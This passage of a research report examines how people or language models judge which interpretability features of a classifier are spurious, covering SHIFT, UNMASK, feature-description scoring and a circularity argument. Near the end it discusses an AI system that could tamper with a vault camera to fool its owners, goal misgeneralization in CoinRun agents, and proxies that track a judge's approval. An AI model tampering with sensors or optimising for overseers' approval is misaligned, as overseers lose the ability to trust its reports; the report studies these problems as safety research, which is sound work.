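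Agreement on new features may be lower, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt to fix disagreements and don't mention testing it on fresh examples. The worse result for gender is odd, since the human judges in SHIFT seem to have recognised it easily. κ tends to be low when one answer is rare, which may partly explain the result. The comparison covers only what a feature is related to, not whether a classifier should use it.

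### Rating every feature against a rubric

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (2025) leaves much more of the decision about which features are spurious to the language model. The model uses a description of the task to rate how relevant each feature is, without anyone naming an unwanted concept such as gender.

The SAE in this study has 65,536 features. At the ImageNet crowd workers' pace of 45 seconds each, one person would need about 819 hours to review them. The language model doesn't depend on a ranking, so a cue like the hummingbird feeder could not be left out just because it ranked sixth.

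The classifiers use activations from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The method is called "self-regularization" because, in its general description, the same model interprets its own features, but in the experiments GPT-4o-mini interpreted them. It received the ten pieces of text that most activated a feature, each at most 32 tokens long, and either summarised what they had in common or answered "Cannot Tell". In a separate conversation, it checked the summary against the text. It then used a rubric written by people to rate the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No".

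Somebody still had to decide which ratings made a feature unintended, and the paper gives two different cutoffs. In the main text, a feature is unintended if it has a clear meaning and gets any rating other than "Yes". In an appendix, it must be rated below "Probably". *Less is Enough*, which uses the same four ratings, rejects only features rated "No". So the same "Maybe" rating would make a feature unintended under the first two rules and acceptable under the third.

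The method doesn't stop at ablating the rejected features, because other features can carry the same information. The paper's example is a job recommender that no longer sees an applicant's gender but does see the name Alice. So the researchers subtract the unintended features from the activations and also train the classifier with an added penalty:

loss = prediction error + β × (|θ · v₁| + |θ · v₂| + …)

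Here θ is the classifier's list of weights, each v is the direction of one unintended feature, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the weights point along an unintended direction, θ · v is far from zero and the loss goes up. The penalty also discourages the classifier from using features that point in nearly the same direction as a rejected one, including some that the language model failed to reject.

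The researchers tested the method on three tasks: detecting toxic messages to a chatbot, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and diagnosing respiratory illness from doctor-patient conversations. They mainly used the F1 score, which for the toxicity task combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages that are flagged. Accuracy would be misleading on the toxicity test, where only 7.33% of messages are toxic and a classifier that flagged nothing would be right almost 93% of the time. F1 improved by 5.59% for toxicity, 0.97% for preferences and 3.03% for diagnosis, compared with the best alternative on each task.

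Subtracting the features without the penalty was not significantly better than training without regularisation. This differs from SHIFT, where a classifier retrained after ablation barely used gender. The tasks here are harder and the classifiers are different, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

It is unclear how much of these gains came from the language model's verdicts. The researchers removed the penalty and the fine-tuning of the SAE in turn to see how much each contributed, but they did not compare the verdicts with a natural control, such as penalising an equal number of features chosen at random. General-purpose ways of restraining a classifier, such as penalising all large weights, did worse, which suggests that the choice of features helped. But those methods also restrain the classifier in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing particular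 features.

The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by looking at examples. It marked a feature for requests for someone's home as relevant to toxicity, and features for the word "According" and for repairing things as irrelevant. The researchers found these judgements reasonable, and most people probably would too. But they report no human ratings for a sample of the features, so there is no estimate of how often GPT-4o-mini was wrong.

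### Proposing cues and testing them by rewriting

*UNMASK* starts by having a language model propose candidates, which it can do because the method deals with patterns in the text instead of internal features. In the main experiment, GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed 625 patterns for natural language inference. For each pattern, it wrote a short program to check whether the pattern is present. One such pattern is that the two sentences share more than two words.

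The sorting happens in this first step. In their prompt, the researchers define the task and ask for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification". Every pattern that GPT-4o returns is therefore a suspected shortcut before anyone has checked whether it correlates with a label or affects a classifier. The later steps cut the 625 patterns to ten by merging duplicates, correcting faulty programs and dropping patterns only weakly linked to a label.

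One of these filters affects which patterns can count as spurious. UNMASK excludes any pattern that appears in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, treating it as part of the label's definition. The pattern with the largest effect on BERT, an older language model, was that the two sentences share more than two words. It appears in 88.5% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. If the cutoff had been 88%, UNMASK would have excluded this shortcut as part of what "follows from" means.

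To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, then labels the rewritten text without being told the correct label. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. A graduate-level reviewer examined 100 accepted rewrites, half of them from a toxicity dataset, and found that 94 had kept their label. This supports the rewriting step but does not show whether the patterns deserved to be called shortcuts.

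On each of two film-review sentiment datasets, the ten patterns that passed the statistical filters were almost all words such as "terrible", "awful" and "excellent". GPT-4o had wrongly proposed these words as inessential to sentiment, and the filters favoured them because words that express an opinion correlate most strongly with it. The rewriting test could be applied to five of the patterns on one dataset and eight on the other, and none of them counted as exploited. The researchers consider this the right outcome because sentiment words are what the task measures.

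The outcome is right, but the test reached it because BERT didn't depend much on these particular words, not because the test measures whether "terrible" belongs to the task. A hostile review is usually still full of hostile phrases after someone removes "terrible", so the classifier's answer hardly changes. On average, the probability moved by less than one point.

The toxicity dataset gave a very different result for similar words. Rewriting comments to remove derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", while keeping the comments toxic, reduced BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. This was the largest effect of the ten patterns, and UNMASK lists insults as a spurious feature of toxicity. But an insult is surely as much a part of toxicity as "terrible" is of a bad review. The results plausibly differ because many toxic comments contain little besides the insult. Another plausible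 reason is that the rewrites often removed several patterns at once, so 66.8 points is an upper limit for insults alone. The rewriting test can show that a classifier relies heavily on a cue, but that reliance may be justified.

UNMASK's verdicts are even less convincing for RewardBench2, a set of chatbot replies sorted into better and worse ones. The researchers had no model to test there, so they relied on the proposals and the statistics. In the dataset's safety section, the strongest "spurious" pattern was refusing a request that involved personal information, and replies with this pattern were always in the better group. Whoever assembled the safety examples may well have intended this, and an engineer who removed the feature from a reward model could make the model worse at scoring replies.

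GPT-4o did better at suggesting patterns to examine. Six of its ten patterns for toxicity mentioned identity groups, such as religions or races, and covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset. GPT-4o had not seen those annotations. The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. Retraining BERT on data balanced using the verified patterns raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier result using hand-labelled groups was 70.1%.

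Retraining the classifier with UNMASK's patterns instead of the list of insults made it more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups, but less accurate on toxic comments about every group. Khani and Liang found the same trade-off when they removed identity words. Someone has to decide whether the trade-off is worth making, because the pattern-finding procedure can't determine that.

### Who wrote the definition?

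Each method relies on a definition that people supplied before the sorting began.

| Method | What people fixed | What the language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels | the unwanted concept and its labels | nothing |
| Automated SHIFT with the filter | the list of concepts and the cut-off | whether a feature is related to a concept |
| Self-regularisation | a rubric for the task and the cut-off | how relevant each feature is to the task |
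| UNMASK | the task definition, the meaning of "spurious" and the statistical thresholds | which patterns to propose, how to rewrite examples and whether the label survives |

The self-regularisation rubric for toxicity follows Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, and the one for helpful replies follows work by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models with human feedback. The choice of rubric affects which features count as relevant. GPT-4o-mini counted requests for someone's home as relevant because looking for a private address violates privacy. Under a rubric that covered only insults and threats, the same feature would probably have been irrelevant, and the classifier would have learned to ignore it.

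The managers of the shop with the email classifier could write a paragraph about what a complaint is and have a language model rate the features. But if the paragraph doesn't mention tone, the rating for exclamation marks will be a guess, presumably based on how people write about complaints in general. That may be a sensible default, though it wouldn't settle which of the managers is right about their own shop.

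### Would five judges be better than one?

Asking several language models and taking the majority answer can correct one model's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

As with the crowd workers, if five judges are each right on 80% of features and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

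Real judges are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose all five misjudge the same 10% of features, and each also makes independent errors on one in nine of the rest, so each is still right 80% of the time. The majority is then right on about 89% of features. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above 90%, because they would all misjudge the same 10%.

The engineer can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by counting how often both are wrong about the same feature, using features with known verdicts. If each judge is right 80% of the time, both would be wrong on 4% of the features when their errors are independent and on 20% when their errors are identical. In the mixed case, the figure is about 11%. Counting how often the judges agree is less informative, because agreement includes all the cases in which both are right.

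The figures in *UNMASK* show how easily errors shared between models can be overlooked. To choose a model for checking labels, *UNMASK* compared six language models with the majority of human annotators on 1,350 pairs of sentences. Five of the six scored between 79.5% and 81.6%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among these five would be right about 94% of the time, but the individual scores don't show whether the errors are independent. The pairs came from a dataset of examples on which people disagree, so I expect many of the same pairs to mislead several models.

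Using models from different companies is a reasonable precaution. UNMASK did this for rewriting and checking, partly because earlier work had found that language models favour text they generated themselves. Mixing models should reduce errors caused by one model's biases, but it would help less with errors caused by similar training text, and not at all with errors in the evidence or the instructions. All five judges would see the same ten pieces of text for a feature. If those left out something important, or if the rubric didn't mention privacy, all five could easily agree on the wrong verdict.

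For a disputed feature, there is also no known correct answer to check the models against. If all five models' answers favored keeping the exclamation marks, the manager who wanted them removed could reply that those answers were based on the same vague definition of a complaint that everybody else uses.

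## Can the judge see what a feature really does?

The judge, whether a person or a language model, usually sees a short description of a feature or a few passages in which it is active. This evidence tends to be a fair guide to what activates the feature most strongly, but a poorer guide to its weaker activations, its behavior on other kinds of text, and its effect on the model's output. A judge who fully understands the task can therefore still remove the wrong feature.

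### Making a description

The usual method starts with the inputs that activate a feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked what the passages had in common. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

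Another method describes a feature by its effect on the model's outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens show roughly what the feature promotes and suppresses. The second sets the feature to a high strength while the model processes 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both versions, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

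### Scoring a description

To score a description, researchers check whether the description alone is enough to predict what the feature does on new text. Another language model nearly always makes the predictions. Three tests of this kind are common.

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
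- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

All three concern inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a description against outputs by amplifying the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then doing the same with two random features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

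### When only the strongest activations fit

Suppose one feature in the shop's email classifier pushes the answer towards "complaint" and is active on 200 of the 1,000 emails. The engineer reads the ten emails with the strongest activations, finds that all ask for a refund, and labels the feature "requests for a refund". But the feature responds to any mention of payment, including "Can I pay by card?"

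| Activation | Emails | Average strength | Emails that ask for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Middle | 80 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Weakest | 100 | 0.5 | 4 |

Sixty of the 1,000 emails ask for a refund, and the feature is active on 54 of those. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use the F1 score for descriptions too:

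precision = active emails that fit the description / all active emails = 54 / 200 = 0.27

recall = active emails that fit the description / all emails that fit it = 54 / 60 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.42

The result of a detection test depends on which emails the engineer picks. If the active emails all come from the top row, the description is right about all of them and about 99% of the inactive ones. If they come from all 200, it is right about only 27% of the active ones.

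Each weak activation has less effect on the answer than a strong one, but there are many of them. The strengths in the table add up to 250, and about 123 of that comes from emails that don't ask for a refund, assuming that strength within each row doesn't depend on whether the email asks for one. A judge who reads "requests for a refund" will reasonably call the feature core, but about half of what the judge has approved is a tendency to treat talk of payment as complaining.

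Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in real SAEs. They tested descriptions of more than 500 features on passages from every tenth of the activation range. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy fell more steeply on weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range covered more, but some were too broad to be much use. For example, "text about money" would cover all 200 of the shop's emails, so it would hardly help a judge decide anything.

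### Patterns that depend on the text

A description can also depend on which collection of text the researcher searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in BERT's last layer. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

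The researchers took 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences, and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random sentences.

| What the ten sentences were | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Those that most activated a neuron | 80% |
| Those furthest along a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences from one collection | 14% |

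Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text. The results for random directions are more worrying, because there is no reason to think those directions mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close to each other, and so alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest ten change when the collection does.

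SAE features might do better than BERT's neurons, because each one is active on fewer inputs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable the scores of SAE features are by scoring about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means all of it did, and values around 0 mean that a feature's score under one condition doesn't predict its score under another. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

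| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the hardest to justify. A feature may score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia because it really does concern code, but a new random draw from the same text shouldn't matter. In simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores barely changed, so someone comparing averages would not notice that the top features had.

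These values would also be low if nearly all the features were equally well described, because there would be few lasting differences between them. Either way, an engineer can't use one score from one draw to decide which descriptions a judge should trust.

High scores can be misleading too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The site cuts each active passage so that the strongest token is usually in the middle. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. With randomly placed marks on the inactive passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880.

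These tests are therefore ambiguous data themselves, because the description and the middle token nearly always give the same answer. There is little sign that the language models relied on the middle token, since they rarely followed it on the few items where it disagreed with the description (16 for each model). The descriptions also contain real information. On passages cut at random places, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths when it had the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

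### Right about inputs, wrong about outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. So the feature seems to promote the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

If this feature affects a filter for violent content, a judge who reads "business competition" will rightly remove it, since bidding wars aren't violent, but one who reads "war" will keep it, and the filter will continue to flag financial news. For another feature, the output description could lead to the right verdict instead.

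The two kinds of description often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both an input test and an output test.

- In 41% of cases, they were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade war.
- In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one.
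- In 13%, they had no clear relation.

Across several thousand features, input descriptions did better on the input test and output descriptions did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in one Llama model, input descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions based on the vocabulary scores. Combining both sources usually worked best. But even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the model's main stream of activations, and 45% to 50% of the time for features inside its layers. Guessing would pass that test 33% of the time.

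Earlier work on neurons was more discouraging. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

Features with better input scores may even have effects that are harder to describe. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well they could describe a feature's inputs and how well they could describe its effects. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description. An engineer who discarded every feature with a poor input score would never show this one to the judge.

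A judge won't see a feature if the inspected text never activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", used output descriptions to write inputs for them, and activated 576. Most of those 576 responded to a prompt of two tokens, the marker that opens a text and one word or piece of a word, so it is not clear how many would matter in ordinary use.

Interpretability scores are a limited guide to what features do. SAEs with higher scores are only somewhat better for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by usefulness for steering. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16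 to 0.42). The more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

When the researchers used only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which were also the best for steering, τ fell to about zero. These figures compare whole SAEs, and amplifying a feature differs from ablating it. But they suggest that an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour shouldn't choose features by how easy they are to describe.

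### Do people and language models agree?

People and language models agree fairly well about which features are interpretable. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4, and compared the resulting ranking of the descriptions with the ranking from each automatic test. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing agreed best with people, but it was also the test that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change they tried, including a change of wording.

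Agreement was higher in a test without descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) looked at four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 64% of the time over 105 features, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Guessing would give 20%. The rank correlation between their results and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.83. The two researchers have far more practice at this than most judges would.

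But this kind of agreement doesn't show that either the person or the language model understands the feature. If the four passages were Quora questions about songs, both would easily spot the odd one out for BERT's neuron 221, but the neuron's responses to text from novels would show that both had missed something.

### Can people spot a cue that nobody mentioned?

Even an accurate explanation helps only if the judge notices what is wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this on 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject.

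Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were normal, and others relied on a cue that the researchers had planted. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

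- heatmaps of the pixels that affected the answer;
- scores for how much the answer depended on concepts chosen in advance, such as floppy ears;
- the training photographs that had most influenced the answer.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
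| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. People who saw training photographs also gave the normal model a median of 3, so the photographs seem to have made them cautious in general. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, so this method is least useful when nobody suspects the cue.

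The researchers also tested explanations without participants, using hand X-rays with a hospital tag added to the images from one age group. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Four heatmap methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and still averaged between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that ignored it. A heatmap can therefore highlight a tag that the model isn't using. When the cue was a blurred background, the heatmaps mostly missed it, scoring from 0.13 to 0.21 for models that relied on it.

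The later paper *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, with a subtitle saying that some explanations "May be Effective" for finding unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation could reveal such a cue, but it doesn't repeat the user study. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can contain a clue that people overlook.

SHIFT's judges had one advantage over these participants. They read a list of features, which might include one labeled "female pronouns", whereas a heatmap can't highlight a tag in a photograph that doesn't contain one. But SHIFT's judges are comparable to the participants who were warned, and Adebayo and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that judges without a warning would do as well.

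### Which errors keep a harmful feature?

Most errors in a description can lead to either mistake, depending on how relevant the wrong description sounds. The examples below are for the shop's classifier.

| Error | Could keep a harmful feature | Could remove a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits only the strongest activations | "Requests for a refund" also responds to every other mention of payment | "Name of a courier firm" also responds to late deliveries in general |
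| The engineer inspected the wrong kind of text | In product reviews the feature responds to anger, but in emails to phone signatures | In news articles it responds to court cases, but in emails to threats to sue |
| The description leaves out the effect on the answer | "Polite thanks" sounds harmless but pushes the answer towards "complaint" | "Order numbers" sounds irrelevant but helps the classifier recognise reports of faulty goods |

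A judge who hasn't thought of a cue will tend to keep it, as the unwarned participants did. By contrast, a false alarm in a heatmap makes people suspect a cue that the model doesn't use, which could lead them to remove a harmless feature.

The shop may not notice either mistake. For the complaint email that the classifier gave a 0.95 probability, nothing changes if the judge wrongly keeps the phone signature. If the judge keeps the signature and wrongly removes the words of grievance, the probability drops to 0.80, and the email still counts as a complaint. The probability falls to about 0.24 only if the judge removes both, assuming their effects on the log odds add. A judge who removes a useful feature is therefore more likely to find out if they have also removed the spurious one.

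## Does the judgement become circular when the feature stands for a goal?

Better descriptions would prevent many of these mistakes, but even an accurate description wouldn't help a judge who can't tell the intended goal from its proxy. The worry behind the charge of circularity is that people turn to a judge because the training data misled the model, but the judge may be misled in the same way. This is a minor problem when the judge has to tell profession from gender, but a serious one when the choice is between what is true and what smart people believe.

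### Five premises

Nobody seems to have set the charge out step by step, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. The training data cannot separate the intended goal from a proxy goal.
2. The people repairing the model therefore ask a judge which features it should rely on.
3. The judge compares the description of each feature with her idea of the task.
4. The description comes from the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs it promotes.
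5. The goal and the proxy look alike in those inputs and outputs.

If all five are true, the description fits the proxy as well as the goal, and the judge has no better basis for choosing between them than the training process had.

Marks gives the first premise a precise form in his post about SHIFT. Suppose one of two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, does the intended task and the other does something similar. On a set A of ambiguous inputs they always give the same answer:

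C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A

The problem is to find out which of the classifiers is more accurate in general, without any labelled example on which they differ. In the hard version, the judge has no classification data from outside A. In the relaxed version, she can look at inputs on which the classifiers differ, but she doesn't have the correct labels.

The first premise is often false in practice, because people can make the missing examples. The shop's engineer could write an enquiry on her own phone and send it to the classifier. In a later discussion with Marks, someone doubted that the problem would come up much if researchers put significant effort into creating data, since interpretability also takes a lot of effort. Marks thinks the structure of some tasks makes such data very hard to get. For example, separating truth from human belief would take correctly labelled statements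 that smart people get wrong, and smart people can't supply those labels.

The second and third premises aren't a problem by themselves. A judge is useful if she knows something that the labels don't contain. Each label in the SHIFT experiment was a 0 or a 1, which fits "nurse" and "woman" equally well. But the judges also had the word "profession", and they knew that "nurse" is a profession and "woman" is not. The shop's managers had no such knowledge when they argued about exclamation marks.

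The fifth premise is about evidence, so Bayes' rule can show what depends on it. Suppose a feature tracks either the goal or the proxy, and the judge reads some passages that activate it. Her odds that it tracks the proxy change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(passages | proxy) / P(passages | goal)

In an invented example, a judge first thinks a feature is equally likely to track gender or profession. She reads ten passages, all of which contain "she" or "her" and none of which mentions anybody's work. She might expect this result half the time from a gender feature and one time in a thousand from a profession feature, so the odds in favour of gender rise from even to 500 to 1. If the passages would look the same either way, the odds stay even, however many she reads.

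### Does general text give the answer away?

The fourth premise is roughly true of current methods, but the inputs don't have to come from the training data. The SHIFT judges read general text, and a commenter on Marks's post suspected that the male nurses and female professors in that text had revealed the answer. If so, SHIFT solved a problem closer to the relaxed version than to the hard one.

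Marks disagrees in his forum comments, collected in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*. He sees no fundamental reason why a judge must have disambiguating examples.

In the formula, he is relying on the odds before the evidence. The ambiguous biographies can't rule out a feature for "she, but only when she is a nurse", though that would be very odd for a network to learn. A judge who starts at 1,000 to 1 against such a feature will still be at 1,000 to 1 after reading any number of ambiguous biographies.

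This defence works only if one of the two possibilities is far-fetched to begin with, which won't be true of every proxy goal. The commenter's point is also limited, because general text can help the judge only if it contains cases where the goal and the proxy diverge and she can recognise them as such.

### Three charges under one name

"Circular" could mean three things here, some more serious than others. The division is this report's own and doesn't come from Marks or anyone else in the debate.

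The mildest objection is that the verdict presupposes a goal. The judge can't call gender irrelevant unless somebody has already decided that the classifier is for professions. This is true of every method, but it doesn't make the verdict circular, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. The SHIFT judges assumed that the classifier should go by profession and concluded that it was going by gender. They could have made the same assumption and found nothing wrong with the classifier.

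So the charge of circularity is harmless as long as people already know what they want. It would become a real objection if they used the repaired model to find out what they want. Suppose one of the shop's managers has the exclamation mark feature removed, then cites the classifier's decisions as proof that tone has nothing to do with complaining. Those decisions would reflect his own assumption, so they couldn't be evidence for it.

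A more serious objection is that the judge has the same ambiguous evidence as the training process. She then has nothing new to go on, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and her verdict is no better than her first guess, but this isn't a logical circle either.

The worst case is when the proxy is the judge's own approval. A feature that tracks what she approves of will, by definition, tend to look good to her, possibly better than a feature that tracks the real goal, so the evidence can favor the wrong feature.

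All three charges could apply to the example of the pupil who works either to learn or to please her teacher. A school that objects to flattery has decided that pupils are there to learn, and few people would disagree. The school can't tell her motive from last year's marks, because she would have earned the same marks with either motive. If it asks the teacher to judge her motive by reading her diary, a pupil who is good at impressing this teacher may well have written a diary that impresses her.

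| Goal / proxy | Does the verdict presuppose a goal? | Is the evidence as ambiguous as the training data? | Is the proxy the judge's own approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession / gender | yes, harmlessly | no | no |
| Reaching the coin / reaching the end of the level | yes, harmlessly | only if the judge sees nothing but training levels | no |
| The object is safe / the camera shows it safe | yes, harmlessly | possibly | only if she trusts the camera too |
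| A statement is true / smart people believe it | yes, harmlessly | yes, for errors nobody has found | yes, if she is one of those people |

### Nurses and coins

Only the harmless charge of circularity applies to the profession and gender case. The judges agreed on the goal, a feature for "she" looks nothing like a feature for "nurse", and no judge's approval is involved. SHIFT's success in this case shows that judges can reach a clear verdict even when the labels are ambiguous. SHIFT might still have missed a cue that nobody suspected, but that would be a problem with the judges' attention rather than with circularity.

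The second pair comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents, which are networks that choose the character's moves, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. An agent that headed for the coin and an agent that headed for the end of the level would therefore have earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

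The researchers knew they wanted the coin, so presupposing this goal is harmless. The second charge depends on what the judge can see. In pictures from the training levels, the coin is always near the wall at the end, and a heatmap might cover both, as it covered the cougar and the wires in the ImageNet study. But the engineer could paint the coin out of a picture and check whether the feature is still active. This test doesn't require anyone to say what the right move would be in the altered picture, so it would be allowed even in the relaxed version of Marks's problem.

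CoinRun shows a difficulty that didn't come up with gender. A feature for coins doesn't prove that the agent is trying to get coins. An agent heading for the end of the level could use the coin as a sign that the end is near. The judge would see the label "coin", approve the feature, and possibly leave the wrong goal in place. An agent might also have learned to keep moving right whatever it sees. It might not need a feature for the end of the level to do that, in which case the judge would have nothing to remove.

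A spurious cue is something the network detects, while a goal has more to do with how the network uses what it detects. Describing features one at a time is better suited to finding cues than goals.

### The diamond and the camera

In Marks's third pair, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. The system could satisfy them by stopping thieves or by tampering with the camera. To catch tampering, the owners want a classifier that takes the sensor readings and the system's planned actions and predicts whether the diamond will still be there. Since their labels come from the camera, training could just as easily produce one that predicts whether the diamond will appear on screen.

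Marks is fairly hopeful about this case. For every input, the bad classifier's answer depends on what the camera will show, while the good classifier shouldn't need to use many of the suspicious concepts involved. He argues that if interpretability tools are useful at all, they should be able to show whether an answer depended on concepts related to cameras.

That may be a little too simple, because the sensor readings are part of the input. A good classifier would presumably also use the camera as evidence about the diamond, much as the flame is evidence of a match, so a judge who removed every camera feature could damage a good classifier. The good and bad classifiers should differ in how they use the camera. Suppose the system plans to hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. A feature for that plan should push the bad classifier towards "safe" and the good one towards "unsafe".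 The judge would therefore need to know how the feature affects the answer, and feature descriptions are often wrong about this.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, raises a deeper doubt. It starts from the hope that looking inside a model might reveal which of two mechanisms led it to predict reassuring sensor readings. When all is well, the model predicts them because the sensors reflect the real world. When somebody has tampered with the sensors, it predicts them because the tampering was designed to produce such readings.

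ARC then asks whether two mechanisms could be different and still be impossible to tell apart in any reasonable amount of time. Its closest example is a test for prime numbers that goes back to Fermat. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a, work out aⁿ, and divide the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8.

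The number 561 passes the test for every a, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. It belongs to a rare group called Carmichael numbers, which pass because of numerical coincidences. Only primes and Carmichael numbers pass, and the test gives the same result for both. Someone who knew only this test and used it to search for primes with an unusual extra property could end up with a Carmichael number without noticing.

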